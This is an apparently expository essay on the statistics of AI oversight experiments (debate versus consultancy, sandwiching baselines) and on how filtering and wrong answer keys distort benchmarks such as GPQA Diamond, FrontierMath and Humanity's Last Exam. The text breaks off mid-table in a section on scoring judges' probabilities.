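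Elasky and colleagues' concern about labels comes from their earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The judge's measured rate of accepting wrong answers was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the increase to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions implied a series of 10 dates but the test required 9. Both debaters followed the instructions, the judge accepted their solutions, and the test marked them wrong. A largely automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. Faulty labels can therefore bias a comparison between protocols as well as add noise, and collecting more questions with the same faults would not remove the bias.

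In the main experiment, a strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Both conditions use the same proposed solutions, so differences between solutions don't add noise to the comparison.

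The measure is macro-F1 rather than accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", an F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so a judge can't do well by accepting nearly everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Questions | Gain from debate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
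| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 coding problems | +14.0 points | +10.5 to +17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 logic puzzles | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 logic puzzles | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 976 coding problems | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 976 coding problems | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 |

All three large gains remain significant after Holm's correction for five tests. The paper contains about 30 comparisons, and Elasky and colleagues don't correct across all of them. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would require a p-value below 0.0017, so the Claude result (p = 0.003) would not be significant.

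The two null results are more informative than most because the paper includes a power calculation for them. The standard errors are about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for the smaller Qwen pair, so the minimum detectable differences are about 3.3 and 4.6 points. Elasky and colleagues therefore interpret the results as evidence against gains above about 3 to 5 points, not as proof that debate has no effect. The confidence intervals, which are a better guide to what the data exclude, rule out gains above 3.7 points for gpt-oss and 3.1 for the smaller Qwen pair.

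A null result on the 120 logic puzzles would have been much weaker evidence that debate has no effect. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 4 to 5 points, so the minimum detectable differences were about 12 and 14 points. If debate had shown no effect on these puzzles, a true gain of 8 points would still have been plausible.

With 976 questions, the choice of prompt and judge matters more than the sampling of questions. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt, the first Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, with an interval from 4.5 to 10.3 that doesn't overlap the original one. Replacing the judge with the 122B model reduced the gain to 3.3 points, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which was no longer significant. The gain shrank because the consultancy score rose from 69.2% to as much as 82.0%, while the debate score stayed between 83.3%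 and 84.7%.

The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer, which seems to have made it reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pair. They did not test the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also depend on the prompt, a possibility that the table's confidence intervals do not account for.

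Their explanation of when debate works depends on an even smaller sample, the five pairs of models. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and failed in the two where the critic was not. There are ten ways to choose two pairs out of five, so an irrelevant variable would put both failures below all three successes one time in ten. The researchers also considered other explanations, which makes it more likely that one would fit by chance.

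The paper calls its explanation a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, opens with the stronger claim that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. Only one of the three judges on the coding problems was above that supposed threshold, so the evidence for it is thin.

### Large gaps and close rankings

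Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 126 GPQA questions, with GPT-4o and Claude as the stronger models. The judge scored 24.6% on its own, 60.9% after reading two independent arguments, 63.9% after a debate and 67.5% after disagreement resolution. Even the smallest improvement, 36 points, is far larger than chance would produce, so access to stronger models clearly helped this judge on these questions.

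The order of the three forms of help is less certain. With 20% discordance, a difference between two of them would have to be about 8 points to be significant, and the largest is 6.6. Even if all three were equally good, the best and worst scores would differ by nearly 5 points on average. A researcher who had to choose one could reasonably pick the highest scorer, but can expect a different order quite often with another 126 questions.

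Sets of 100 to 200 questions can usually reveal differences of 15 points or more, but ranking protocols that are 3 points apart takes more than 1,700 questions at 20% discordance. Researchers usually refine a method in small steps, so a set large enough to show that debate works may be far too small to show which version works best.

### When many small sets add up

Several small experiments can together provide strong evidence even when none is significant alone, for example if debate wins by a few points on one question set after another.

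Counting significant results can miss a real gain that is spread across several tasks. Suppose debate adds 4 percentage points on each of five tasks, with 128 questions each and 20% discordance. Each task has only about a 17% chance of giving a significant result, so an experiment would typically produce one significant result and four nonsignificant ones. A test that combines all 640 questions has a 62% chance of detecting the gain.

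However, the sets have to provide independent evidence. Disagreement resolution won ten of twelve comparisons, and a result at least that lopsided in either direction would happen less than 4% of the time if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the twelve comparisons come from two judges who saw the same six sets of questions, and the judges' scores under disagreement resolution were nearly identical because the consultants had usually settled the answer already. If we average the two judges, disagreement resolution wins on five of six sets, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time. This count ignores the size of the gains, which is the better evidence here.

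The effect also has to be similar across sets, or there must be enough sets to measure how much it varies. In the five-task example, if the true benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points and the researchers want to generalize to other such tasks, the chance of detecting the average gain falls from 62% to about 29%. More questions from the same five tasks would help only a little.

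The results also vary between models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi as consultants, but by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. The overall average of 12.9 describes neither pair well, and two pairs are far too few to predict the result for a third.

Adding more question sets doesn't remove an error they all share. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But all nine used consultants who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so winning on all nine is weak evidence of how debate compares with a consultant that chooses its own answer. Similarly, a prompt that lowers the baseline's score could give debate a consistent advantage on any number of question sets.

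Finally, researchers who combine experiments have to include every question set they tried, and the experiments have to measure the same thing. These three don't, because the first compares debate with direct answering, the second with disagreement resolution and the third with consultancy. In the first, researchers assigned the debaters opposing answers, while in the third, the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues decline to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones because the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. An average over the three experiments would have a narrow confidence interval, but it would not estimate how well any particular protocol works.

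## How filtering distorts the human baselines

In a sandwiching experiment, a protocol succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between non-experts and experts. Researchers often take the size of that gap from published human baselines, the accuracies reported for each group on the question set. These baselines can be badly wrong on a filtered set, because they often come from the same people whose answers were used to choose which questions to keep.

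### An example with equally hard questions

Suppose a team collects 1,000 questions, and every expert has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. Two experts try each question, and the team keeps the roughly 423 that both get right. The experts' measured accuracy on those questions is 100%, but new experts would still score 65% on them, because the 423 are no easier than the 577 the team threw away. The extra 35 points come from keeping only the questions that the first two experts happened to get right.

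Filtering has the reverse effect on non-experts, lowering their measured accuracy. Suppose each non-expert has a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, three of them try each question, and the team keeps questions that at most one of the three got right. Out of 1,000 questions, about 287 would receive no correct answers and about 444 would receive exactly one. The team would keep these 732 questions (after rounding), on which the non-experts gave 444 correct answers in 2,195 attempts, or 20%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, yet new non-experts would again score 34% on the same questions.

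Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the result a researcher wants to measure also determines which cases they include. If new people then answer the same questions, their scores move back towards the original averages (regression to the mean), because the luck that helped select the questions doesn't repeat.

Filtering can bias models' scores in the same way. OpenAI discarded some FrontierScience tasks because its own models had solved them, so it expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models (*Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025). Filtering also affected the human baseline for the story questions that Michael and colleagues used for debate. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, so those readers' accuracy on them is 100% by construction.

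### When some questions really are harder

Real questions differ in difficulty, and some are faulty, so filtering changes the set itself as well as the measurement. Part of the wider gap between experts and non-experts is therefore real. The next example keeps the overall averages of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts but has three kinds of question. It assumes that 26% of the questions are faulty, which is Rein's upper estimate for the full GPQA collection. On these, both groups match the answer key only as often as they would by guessing.

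| Kind of question | Share of collection | Experts | Non-experts | Share of kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 26% | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Sound, harder for non-experts | 37% | 79% | 20% | 64% |
| Sound, easier for non-experts | 37% | 79% | 54% | 32% |

The team keeps a question if both experts answer it correctly and at most one of three non-experts does. This removes nearly all the faulty questions and many of the easier ones. New experts would score 77% on the remaining questions, and new non-experts would score 31%.

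| | Experts | Non-experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collected questions | 65% | 34% | 31 points |
| Kept questions, equal difficulty: new people | 65% | 34% | 31 |
| Kept questions, equal difficulty: validators' own answers | 100% | 20% | 80 |
| Kept questions, varied difficulty: new people | 77% | 31% | 46 |
| Kept questions, varied difficulty: validators' own answers | 100% | 18% | 82 |

When question difficulty varies, filtering actually widens the gap by 15 points, but the validators' own answers suggest that it widens by 51. The figures from those answers are also almost the same in both examples, so nobody could tell from them whether the filter had selected better questions or only ones that passed by chance.

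A non-expert score below 25% can reflect real performance. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* notes that GPQA's wrong options were designed to attract non-experts. On some questions, it found a similar pattern among models, with weaker ones answering almost at random and stronger ones agreeing on a plausible wrong option. The example therefore puts non-experts at 20% on the harder questions. But their true average on the kept questions is 31%, and the selection alone lowers their observed score to 18%.

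The example probably understates how many faulty questions pass the filter. Rein points out that some mistakes are predictable, so an expert can work out which answer the writer had in mind. Questions with such mistakes pass more often than they would if experts were guessing. Rein puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and suspects it is near the top of that range.

### What the published figures measure

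At least four expert figures for GPQA are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Whose answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Expert validators | Full collection (546) |
| 74% | Expert validators, with acknowledged mistakes counted as agreement | Full collection (546) |
| 81% | Expert validators | Diamond (198) |
| About 70% | New experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond (198) |

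In the post for NYU, Rein gets the 74% by adding to the validators' 65% the quarter of disagreements that they attributed to their own mistakes (65 + 0.25 × 35 ≈ 74). This is an estimate of the share of questions with an answer that specialists can agree on, and no group of experts scored 74%. Zollicoffer and colleagues wrongly describe it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions the experts later identified as flawed, but the mistakes were the validators' own.

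Selection affects the expert validators' 81% score the most. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives it as 81.3% in the text and 81.2% in a chart. At least one of the two expert validators got each Diamond question right, so their score could not have been below 50%, however hard the questions were. With two answers per question, 81.3% corresponds to 322 correct answers out of 396. Both experts were therefore right on 124 questions, and the other 74 entered through the exception for demonstrable mistakes.

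The "expert baseline" on Diamond therefore largely reflects how often the GPQA team used the exception. Without it, Diamond would have had 124 questions and an expert accuracy of 100%. A more generous exception would have lowered that figure, even though the experts' knowledge would have been the same. If new experts resembled the original ones, the rule would overstate their accuracy whatever the mix of question difficulties, because it admits only questions that at least one validator answered correctly.

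The rule limits non-expert accuracy on Diamond to 33.3%, because at most one of the three non-expert validators could have been right on any question. If all questions were equally hard, their accuracy would be about 20%, as in the first example. The widely quoted 34% is their average for the full collection and cannot be their accuracy on Diamond.

The fourth figure comes from people who had no part in the filtering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that its o1 model was the first to surpass them. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (December 2025) gives the expert baseline for GPQA as 70% and credits that number to the 2023 GPQA paper. But 70% matches none of the three figures from the original validators, and it almost certainly comes from the experts OpenAI recruited.

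If the new group's 70% is taken at face value, about 5 points of the 16-point rise from 65% to 81% come from real improvement in the questions and 11 come from selection. This split is rough. If each question got one answer, the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 64% to 76%, which excludes 81% but not 65%. The two groups may also have differed, since GPQA's validators answered questions in their own field, whereas OpenAI describes its recruits only as experts with PhDs. If some recruits answered questions outside their specialty, 70% is too low for specialists, and selection accounts for less than 11 points.

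An expert's score can depend heavily on specialty. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered a sample of 600 questions before they saw the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions within his own domain.

### When models "passed the experts"

Two organisations name different models as the first to beat human experts on Diamond. OpenAI named o1 in September 2024. Stanford HAI named o3, which scored 87.7% that December, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the claim. Both are right for the baselines they chose, since OpenAI compared o1 with its new experts and Stanford HAI compared o3 with the original validators.

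| Baseline | First OpenAI model above it | Its score | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | o1-preview | 73.3% | September 2024 |
| About 70% | o1-preview | 73.3% | September 2024 |
| 74% | o1 | 77.3% | September 2024 |
| 81% | o3 | 87.7% | December 2024 |

These are scores for single answers. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, o1-preview scored 78.3% and also passed the 74% line. The choice of baseline moved the date by only three months because models were improving quickly. If progress had been slower, the same 16-point gap could have put years between the two announcements.

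O1's lead over the new experts was also less secure than the announcement suggests. O1 led by about 7 points on 198 questions, but an unpaired test would require nearly 9 for significance. A paired test with the usual reduction in noise would require about 6, but that doesn't account for the experts themselves being a sample. The lead also depended on physics, where OpenAI reports 92.8% for o1, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the experts scored about 70% in every subject, o1 outscored them in physics but not in chemistry.

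Several popular sources attach the full collection's figures to Diamond. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as 198 questions on which experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* does the same, and Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* lists a human score of about 69%, while the description below it gives 65%. *USA* contradicts itself by saying that both expert validators answered every Diamond question correctly and that experts score about 65% on Diamond. The misplaced 65% happens to be closer to the new experts' score than the 81% measured on Diamond.

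The choice of baseline hardly matters for today's best models, because they score well above all four figures, but it still matters for experiments that measure how much a protocol improves people's scores.

### How much room a protocol has

The gap between non-expert and expert accuracy limits the gain a sandwiching experiment can show. If the original expert validators scored 81% on Diamond and the non-experts about 18%, the gap seems to be about 63 points. OpenAI's new experts scored about 70%. OpenAI did not recruit non-experts, but if new ones would score 31%, as in the second example, the actual gap is about 39 points.

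Using the validators' scores as baselines can make a protocol look better or worse than it is. Suppose a team gives non-experts a protocol that has no effect. They score 31%, and the team compares this with the non-expert validators' 18%. The protocol appears to add 13 points, more than the 9 or so that an experiment on Diamond can reliably detect, but the entire gain is regression to the mean. Conversely, a protocol that brought judges up to the level of new experts would still appear to fall 11 points short of the expert validators.

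Debate experiments often have even less room, because they keep only one wrong option. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random. With two options instead of four, non-experts would rise from 31% to 54% and experts from 70% to 80%, so the gap between them would shrink from 39 points to 26. Scaling the validators' figures the same way would suggest a gap of 42 points.

An overstated gap also leads to experiments that are too small. If a team believed the validators' figures and expected debate to close a third of the gap, it would plan for a gain of 14 points. With 20% of questions discordant, detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 80 questions. The real gain would be a little under 9 points, and detecting it would take about 210 questions, slightly more than Diamond has.

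Even strict filtering does not bias a comparison in which new judges answer the same questions with debate and without help, because their unaided accuracy is measured afresh. It does bias the comparison when a team saves money by using the validators' score instead of having new judges answer without help. The upper baseline, the experts' accuracy, matters less when the model giving help is far better than the experts, since a judge who simply trusts the model may score above them.

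### Recruiting a fresh group

The remedy is to have new people answer the kept questions and to report their accuracy. This costs much less than building the set. At the pay and times that Rein reports, one new expert answer to each of the 198 Diamond questions would cost about $5,000. One new non-expert answer to each, at 35 minutes per answer, would cost about $11,600. The total of roughly $16,500 is 14% of what GPQA cost to build.

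With one answer per question, the margin of error would be about 6.4 points for each baseline and about 9 points for the gap between them, if all answers were independent. The answers won't be independent, because each person answers several questions. If ten experts answered about 20 questions each, and their skill varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for the expert baseline would grow from 6.4 to 8.8 points. Spreading the questions over more people reduces this problem, as long as each person still answers questions in their own specialty.

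The new group should otherwise work under the same conditions as the first, with similar time limits, pay and web access. OpenAI's 2024 group is the main example for Diamond, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe those conditions or state how many experts took part. *ChemExplain* gives more detail and reports that its best chemist scored 80.0%. Picking the best of eight people is also selection on the outcome, so that chemist would probably score a little lower on new questions. But with 600 questions per person, chance would put the best of eight equally skilled chemists less than 3 points above the average, so most of the 6.7-point lead probably reflects skill.

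A team that cannot afford new experts can get a better estimate from its existing answers by selecting questions using only the first expert's answers and then scoring only the second expert on them. Because the second expert's luck did not affect which questions were selected, this score is a fair estimate of expert accuracy on the questions that pass the looser filter. In the example with three kinds of question, it would be within about 3 points of the 77% that new experts would score on the final set, while the validators' answers overestimate that score by 23 points.

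A group of experts is no longer fresh once the team uses its answers to remove questions. If the new experts expose a faulty question, the team should correct or drop it. But if the team drops every question the experts got wrong, their accuracy on the rest will again be 100%, and the team will need another group.

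## Published conclusions that changed with the choice of questions

Replacing part of a question set can change a conclusion in three ways.

A new question set may have a different mix of easy and hard questions. A judge who correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones scores 70% on an even mix, but 60% if three-quarters of the questions are hard. If debate helps only on hard questions, its measured benefit also grows by half, even though the protocol is the same.

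The new set may have fewer wrong answer keys. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the rate at which it happens to match the wrong keys:

score = (1 − e)a + e × m

Wrong answer keys can change the order of the models if some models match them more often than others. If no model ever matches a wrong key, every score shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same.

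Finally, scores differ by chance between two sets of the same quality and difficulty, by an amount that the standard error predicts.

When a conclusion changes with the choice of questions, researchers can often tell whether the cause was a new mix of difficulty, corrected answer keys, or chance. A new mix of difficulty doesn't affect scores on the questions that both sets share. Corrected keys affect scores only on the corrected questions and usually raise them. Chance raises some models' scores and lowers others'. The best-documented cases are rankings of models rather than oversight experiments, but the same reasoning applies to both.

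### o3's two scores on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. Crouse (*OpenAI's o3*, 2025) points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed in the meantime.

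Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested that its o3 result may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts), more computing time, or different problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested o3 on 290.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which would be about four standard errors if both sets were random draws from the same kind of problem and nothing else had changed.

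A harder mix of problems cannot explain the whole gap either. o3's score of 25% on 180 problems means that it solved 45. If the later set of 290 included all 180, solving those 45 and none of the 110 new problems would still have given 15.5%. The later set excludes ten problems that Epoch AI has made public. Even if all ten came from the original 180 and o3 had solved every one, its other 35 solutions would have given 12%.

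The way OpenAI ran o3 could explain the gap by itself. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later one. Both December scores came from the same model and presumably the same problems, so running o3 differently was enough to move its score between 10% and 25%.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, that the released model also differed from the one it had demonstrated. The Decoder reports that the version demonstrated in December scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with low computing effort and the released version 41%, although "low" may not have meant the same amount of computing for both. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

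Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI appears to have published runs that change one factor at a time, so the 15 points cannot be divided exactly among the factors. The choice of problems could have contributed at most about 13 points, and probably far fewer, because it would have contributed 13 only if o3 could solve none of the new problems.

OpenAI's access to the answers is another possible factor. It commissioned 300 problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Researchers could test whether access raised a model's scores by comparing its results on the two groups of problems, but with only 50 problems in one group, they could reliably detect only a large advantage. If a model scored 25% on the other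 250, the comparison would have 80% power only if its score on the 50 were as low as about 11%.

### The FrontierMath audit

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1–4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven of the 50 in Tier 4. Earlier human reviews had found errors in only about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied. A review that finds few errors in a hard question set is therefore weak evidence that the set has few.

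*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that every model's score rose after FrontierMath was revised, while the rankings stayed similar. Chance would not have raised every score, and removing 12 problems could have made the set only slightly easier. The corrected answer keys explain the pattern best. FrontierMath asks for an exact number or another mathematical object, so models rarely match a wrong key by luck. A model that solved every problem but matched none of the wrong keys would have scored only about 57% on the original Tiers 1–3.

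That ceiling casts doubt on an earlier estimate of how much of the benchmark models could solve. Before the audit, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that they had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. It estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. The 57% matches the ceiling exactly, but this is probably a coincidence, since models may have matched the answer key on some faulty problems. Still, many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the key. On the corrected Tiers 1–3, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%.

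Digital Applied gives Tier 4 scores for two systems before and after the correction, partly from secondary leaderboards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, which Digital Applied attributes mostly to the corrected problems. The correction probably explains about two-thirds of the rise, and chance or different settings probably explain the rest. The earlier score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If all 17 were among the 29 that Epoch AI left unchanged, GPT-5.5 solved 59% of those, and should have scored about 59% on the new set if the corrected problems were equally hard. To reach 72.5% through corrections alone, it would have had to solve all twelve corrected problems.

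The score of the second system, Google's AI co-mathematician, rose from 48% to 75.6%. The correction can explain the whole rise, because the same calculation predicts 79%.

The co-mathematician stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 after the correction, but its lead shrank from 12.5 points to 3.1. A correction can therefore change the gaps between models without changing their ranking. Rankings are also uncertain for reasons unrelated to wrong answer keys. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI ranks Claude Fable 5 first, while a leaderboard that Digital Applied cites puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.7 points, or about two problems.

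The way an answer key is audited can bias the corrected scores. If reviewers mainly examine problems where models disagree with the key, they will find errors that lower the models' scores and miss errors that the models share. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review of the problems flagged by its AI-assisted review, which guards against bad corrections but not against errors that were never flagged.

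### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The exam's organisers then did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

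The flagging rule matters because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose three reviewers check each question independently, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions. About 14% of sound questions would receive at least one objection, but fewer than 1% would receive two or more. Requiring two objections before discarding a question would therefore save many sound questions, but it would also keep more flawed ones.

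The requirement that leading models fail every submitted question probably increased the share of wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues received over 70,000 submissions, of which 13,000 met this requirement and went to human review. If only 4% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those met the requirement, they would have made up 22% of the questions reviewed. The reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's filter, by contrast, removes most questions with wrong keys.

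In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions using experts and repeated attempts by models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions, averaged over five attempts. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

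| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
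| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Across all questions, every score rose by 8 to 12 points and the ranking stayed the same, except that the correction broke a tie. These changes are several times larger than the margins of error on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard, which are at most 2 points and account for the sampling of questions but not for wrong answer keys.

On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, 2.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. That lead could easily be chance, because the gains in the table imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions, or roughly 560, were repaired.

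GPT-5.2's gain relative to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be due to chance. On the unrepaired questions, the table implies that Gemini scored about 48% and GPT-5.2 about 40%. On the repaired ones, GPT-5.2 leads by 3.5 points. The swing is more than four standard errors. The repaired questions may suit GPT-5.2 better. Zhai and colleagues repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classified questions in less easily checked fields as uncertain. They also used models, which they don't name, to suggest repairs. If GPT-5.2 or a similar model was among them, the new answer keys may favour GPT-5.2.

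In the original scores on repaired questions, models also matched the faulty answer keys at different rates, from 7.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a quarter of the questions faulty, that difference amounts to about 3 points on the whole test. A model with DeepSeek's match rate would need to be about 4 points more accurate on the other questions to tie with a model that has Claude's. Rankings of models with close scores are therefore unreliable on a faulty set, even with unlimited questions.

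Replacing questions doesn't always change scores. When Phan and colleagues finalised the set in April 2025, they removed questions that users had correctly reported as faulty and questions that models could easily look up, then replaced some of them from a backup pool. Models scored about the same as before.

Phan and colleagues describe how the Center for AI Safety, one of the benchmark's organisers, corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones in a newer version, HLE-Rolling. The corrections should raise scores, while the harder questions should lower them. If a model scored the same on both versions, the corrections might have had no effect, or the harder questions might have offset their effect. Separate scores for the unchanged, corrected and new questions would show which explanation is right.

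### GPQA Diamond near 100%

The best models now miss so few of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond that a few errors in the answer key could determine their ranking. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra therefore misses seven or eight questions, and leads by about two questions.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows similar results for September 2026, although the top model there is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%, or 189 questions. The ten best models are within 4.5 questions of each other (half-questions are possible because Vals AI uses two prompts), less than the minimum of six needed for significance in an exact McNemar test. Vals AI also scores Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.9 points lower than Artificial Analysis does, a difference nearly as large as the one-point lead. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

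Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, so up to 51 could be faulty. But a faulty question can still have a usable answer key. In Rein's example about Kraus operators, an expert chose the answer in the key despite the question's faulty wording.

The models' scores provide another estimate of how many keys are wrong. If GPT-6 Astra correctly answers every question whose key is correct, all its apparent mistakes come from wrong keys. The total number of wrong keys is then the number of apparent mistakes plus the number of wrong keys that its answers match.

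| Share of wrong keys the model matches | Wrong keys that would explain a score of 96.3% |
|---|---|
| None | 7 (3.7%) |
| One in four | 10 (4.9%) |
| Half | 15 (7.4%) |
| Three-quarters | 29 (14.8%) |

If the model makes any real mistakes, there are fewer wrong keys than the table shows. For 8% of the keys to be wrong, the model would then have to match more than half of the wrong ones. This is possible because some mistakes are predictable, and because GPQA's questions and answers are public, so models may have learned the key during training. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that the keys are correct.

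Rein suggests treating the share of sound questions as a ceiling, above which scores increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. If the answer key were wrong on eight questions, a model that always gave the true answer would score 96.0%. A model could score higher only by giving wrong answers that matched the key.

### How wrong keys affect a comparison of protocols

Oversight experiments compare protocols on the same questions, so a wrong key affects both. It still makes the better protocol look less useful. Suppose each question has two options and the key marks the wrong one. If debate leads the judge to the true answer, the experiment counts that as a mistake. A judge with true accuracy a then matches a wrong key with probability 1 − a:

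score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = (1 − 2e)a + e

The final e is the same for both protocols and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

Wrong answer keys shrink the measured difference between two protocols without reducing the noise. When the protocols give different answers to a two-option question, exactly one matches the key, whether or not the key is correct. Wrong keys therefore don't change the number of discordant questions, and they barely affect the standard error. If a fraction e of the keys is wrong, researchers need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions to detect the same true difference. The table shows the effect on Diamond with 20% of questions discordant.

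| Share of wrong keys | Measured share of the true difference | Questions needed, relative to a perfect key | Minimum detectable true difference on Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 times | 8.9 points |
| 4% | 92% | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| 8% | 84% | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| 18% | 64% | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 | none |

The last cell has no value because the formula gives 22 points, more than 20% discordance allows.

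If 8% of the answer keys are wrong, an experiment would need about 280 questions to match the statistical power of 198 questions with perfect keys. If at most 4% are wrong, the errors are a minor problem compared with the small number of questions.

The table assumes that whenever the key is wrong, the other option is right. This assumption can fail when researchers pair the keyed answer with one randomly chosen alternative, as Kenton and colleagues did with GPQA. If the key is wrong and one of the three alternatives is right, the right answer has only a one-in-three chance of being included. Otherwise both options are wrong, and better judging has no advantage. On average, the measured difference is then (1 − 4e/3) times the true difference, where e is the key's error rate, and an 8% error rate requires 1.25 times as many questions instead of 1.4.

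The effect is worse if wrong keys are concentrated among the questions where a protocol helps most. Suppose debate helps only on the hardest 40% of questions, and all the wrong keys are there. If 8% of all questions have wrong keys, then 20% of the hardest ones do. If the other option on each of these wrongly keyed questions is the true answer, the experiment measures only 60% of debate's real benefit and needs 2.8 times as many questions to detect it.

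## How to get more evidence from a fixed validation budget

A team that cannot afford more expert-checked questions can try to learn more from each one or add cheaper ones. Wang observes that a model may do a lot of work on a question, but the score records only whether the answer was right. Smaller and harder sets will therefore probably need to produce more information per question.

### Scoring the judge's probability

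A right-or-wrong score ignores how sure the judge was. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to the correct answers of four questions with two options each:

| Question | Direct answering | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 45% | 48% |
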